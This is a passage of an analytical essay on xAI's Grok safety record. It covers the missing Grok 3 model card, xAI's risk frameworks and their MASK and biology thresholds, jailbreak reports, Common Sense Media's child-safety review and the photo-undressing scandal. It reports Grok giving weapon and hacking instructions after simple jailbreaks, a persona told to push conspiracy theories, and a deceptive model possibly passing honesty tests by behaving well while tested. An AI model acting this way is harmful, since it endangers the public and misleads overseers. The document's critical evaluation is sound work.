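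The first problem suggests that content controls are harder to separate than the cinema comparison implies. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, made a similar point about Grok, telling Business Insider (2025) that a company that does not ban unpleasant material outright has "more gray areas" to police.

This objection is valid but narrow, because it concerns permitted sexual content turning into illegal sexual content. It is no reason to think that Sexy made Grok more helpful to somebody building a weapon. OpenAI's failure to solve these problems also doesn't prove that xAI had failed. According to the AFP report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding anything. xAI had put its persona on sale without publishing any such research.

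### What was missing when Grok 3 launched

xAI's release of Grok 3 without a model card is better evidence of weak safety practice in February 2025 than the voice personas are. Without one, outsiders could not tell who had tested the model for dangerous abilities, how, or what they had found. The written announcement two days later added benchmark scores but no safety results. xAI published its first model card only in August, for Grok 4, according to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025).

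xAI did have a draft safety policy. It dated the first version 10 February, a week before the launch, and promised an updated policy within three months (xAI, 2025). In a version dated 20 February, xAI (2025) said it intended to test future models for dangerous knowledge before releasing them, and to have internal and external teams attack their safeguards. It had not yet chosen the pass marks, and the draft gives most of them as "X%" with an example beside each.

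The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development". xAI later disclosed that Grok 3 had begun training in about September 2024, so the draft did not cover it. xAI also did not say that it had followed the draft voluntarily. The same disclosure gives about the same starting date for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, so the draft, read literally, exempted that model too.

Meanwhile, users reported that Grok 3 would give dangerous answers. Within about a day of the launch, one experienced tester said that an old prompt had got past its guardrails on the first attempt and that Grok 3 had then given instructions for weapons and hacking. Over the following week, others found that much simpler tricks worked, including mild taunting. xAI patched at least some of these weaknesses, which it could do quickly because Grok 3 ran on the company's own servers, where one change reaches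 every user.

These reports support the charge of carelessness better than the personas do. The possible victims of a weapon haven't opted in, so the argument from adult choice doesn't apply to them. The answers also failed xAI's own standard, since the draft set out to make Grok refuse such requests, whereas Unhinged was designed to swear. And the users were typing to ordinary Grok, without a persona. Axios had found that version largely mainstream, and Karpathy had thought it too sensitive about ethics, so Grok's tone was a poor guide to its safety.

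The February evidence also has limits. Most of it consists of social-media posts, and the posters generally had no way to check whether the instructions would work. Determined users have broken the guardrails of every major chatbot, so the case against xAI rests on how little effort it took to break Grok 3's. The missing model card shows a lack of disclosure but not necessarily a lack of testing, since xAI may have run tests that it didn't publish. OpenAI wasn't especially open that month either, having treated a launch to its $200-a-month subscribers as less than a full release for some safety purposes. Still, if xAI had reassuring test results, it could have answered its critics by publishing them, and it published none for Grok 3 at launch.

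### The safety frameworks that followed

xAI missed its three-month deadline by about three months. xAI (2025) dated the new *Risk Management Framework* 20 August. It deals mainly with malicious use, especially weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure, and with loss of control, meaning an AI system that its developers can no longer direct or stop.

This time the company set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to a question asked neutrally and then under pressure to lie. xAI had also consulted outside specialists about which steps to block for biological and chemical weapons, and it described filters that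 check conversations for those topics.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes both limits. Its author argues that a model hiding its real goals could pass MASK by behaving honestly during the test, and that a limit of one half would be far too lenient even if the benchmark measured the right thing. That limit is also more lenient than it looks, because evading a question doesn't count as lying. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases on MASK but was honest in only 14%, with evasions and similar responses making up the rest. Meeting the 1-in-20 limit on a fixed list of questions offers little protection if a user can find one trick that works every time.

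The author also tried Grok 4 about a week after xAI published the framework and a model card reporting very low answer rates. Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for help with a chemical weapon. It later stopped, apparently because xAI added a filter. This was one person's informal test, but it resembles what happened in February, when outsiders found dangerous answers after release and xAI then blocked some of them. It is the most relevant later evidence on severe misuse, and it doesn't involve a persona.

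The framework and the personas do conflict on one point, honesty. xAI wrote in the framework that it uses system prompts to tell its models not to deceive or deliberately mislead users. Two days earlier, Grok's persona prompts had been exposed, and one of them told the model to convince people of conspiracy theories. xAI may have regarded role-play as an exception, but the framework's rules on honesty don't include one.

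On 30 December, xAI (2025) replaced this document with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, written to comply with a new California law. The new framework kept the two main risk categories and both numerical limits. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) gave cyberattacks their own category, added large-scale manipulation, and made safety evaluations a condition of public release, but no longer stated the two limits.

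Neither 2025 framework nor the 2026 version treats sexual content, children's access or personas as a risk to manage. The 2026 version mentions vulnerable groups only in a list of possible research methods. This omission is limited evidence of weak safety practice. The California law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and a voice that flirts with teenagers falls outside that definition, however bad it is. A company would normally deal with it through age checks, content filters and terms of service. Judging whether xAI's measures worked requires looking at the product, not the frameworks.

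### Could children reach the personas?

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok from November 2025 to January 2026 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Its testers created accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and tried the iPhone app, the website and Grok's account on X. In the app, they gave true ages on some accounts and false ones on others. They tested text, voice, images, video and animated companions, with and without Kids Mode, a setting meant to restrict what young users see. They avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers wouldn't know.

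The age-check tests covered the same personas that xAI released in February 2025. The website never asked for an age, and it gave teenagers access to Sexy and the conspiracy persona. The app asked for an age but accepted any answer, so a child could reach the adult personas by lying. A teenager who told the truth got only ordinary chat, two children's voice modes and a red panda companion called Good Rudi. Grok also failed to adjust when testers mentioned their teachers or schoolwork.

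Even with Kids Mode on, testers got sexualized images, cruel jokes and language that minimized sexual assault. In long conversations, Good Rudi began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and produce sexual content like theirs. This could happen if a single model plays every character and only its instructions keep them separate, but the review doesn't establish the cause.

Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and gave it the same rating on seven of eight principles. It rated Grok "High Risk" on the eighth, use of data.

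Common Sense Media's review is also relevant to the quieter personas. It found that Grok supported false claims about vaccines. When a tester described hearing voices, Grok offered an elaborate theory about government surveillance and did not suggest getting help. The review doesn't specify which mode produced each answer, so they may not all come from the conspiracy persona, but they do show that the danger to vulnerable users was real.

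The findings date from almost a year after the voice mode's release, when xAI had already extended the personas beyond paying iPhone users, so they can't show how easily a child could have reached Sexy in its first week. xAI also isn't the only AI company with a poor rating. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that in October 2026 Common Sense Media also called OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk, saying that it had failed in five key areas. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, wrote that the promised guardrails were not working. OpenAI had at least built a separate product for teenagers, while Grok's website offered an 18+ persona without asking users their age.

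### The companions and the workers who reviewed sexual material

The companions that xAI introduced in July 2025 are different characters from the voice personas, but the policy behind them is similar. They have animated bodies and can keep up a relationship with the user over time. Ani, the best known, steers conversations toward sex. Early press reports said that Ani remained available in Kids Mode. By the time Common Sense Media ran its tests, an app account that gave the user's real age could open only Good Rudi. xAI may have tightened the setting, though Good Rudi's lapses partly undid the benefit.

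xAI also gave the companions features that the voice personas are not known to have had. Users could unlock clothing for a character by talking to it regularly, and the app sent notifications inviting them to resume sexual scenarios. Those features raise concerns about dependence that go well beyond a rude voice on a menu. It would be unfair to count them against the February release.

In September 2025, some xAI workers told Business Insider that they had come across sexual material on the job, including AI-generated material showing child abuse. The outlet listed "sexy" and "unhinged" among Grok's provocative functions, alongside a stripping avatar and an image generator with a "spicy" setting, but it did not trace the illegal material to the voice personas. The accounts are also ambiguous evidence of weak safety practice, since workers see such material partly because a company has people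 looking for it. Business Insider noted that many AI companies were struggling with the same problem. The accounts do show that users were producing illegal content with AI tools, so the policing problem that Pfefferkorn described is more than theoretical.

### The image scandal of 2025–26

In the worst failure, which involved none of the personas, X users posted photographs of real people and told Grok to undress them, and Grok published the results. Common Sense Media dates the first cases to about June or July 2025 and the surge to December. It cites a Bloomberg count of nearly 6,700 requests an hour for sexualized images by early January. Most of the targets were women and girls, and some of the images were illegal because they showed minors. Several governments opened investigations, and some blocked the service.

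heise online had grouped Grok's voice mode and image generator together in February 2025 as products with few security measures. The scandal largely bears out that judgment of the image generator. It is weaker support for reading carelessness into the personas, because a person in a photograph never picked anything from a menu. The defense of Unhinged and Sexy relies on the listener's consent, and here the people harmed had given none.

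xAI's response does reveal something about how much protection a paid feature offers. On 9 January it moved image generation behind a subscription. Common Sense Media objected that this earned money from the abuse instead of stopping it. Payment may keep some children out and make users easier to identify, but it does nothing for the person in the picture.

The response was also slow by xAI's own standard. In its August framework, the company wrote that it watched how the public used Grok on X and responded rapidly to risks, and that outside reports of problems are less useful because most AI use is private. The undressing requests were public, on a platform that Musk owned, but xAI didn't restrict editing of real people's photographs until 15 January. When testers tried again that day with a free account, they still found it relatively easy to produce revealing images.
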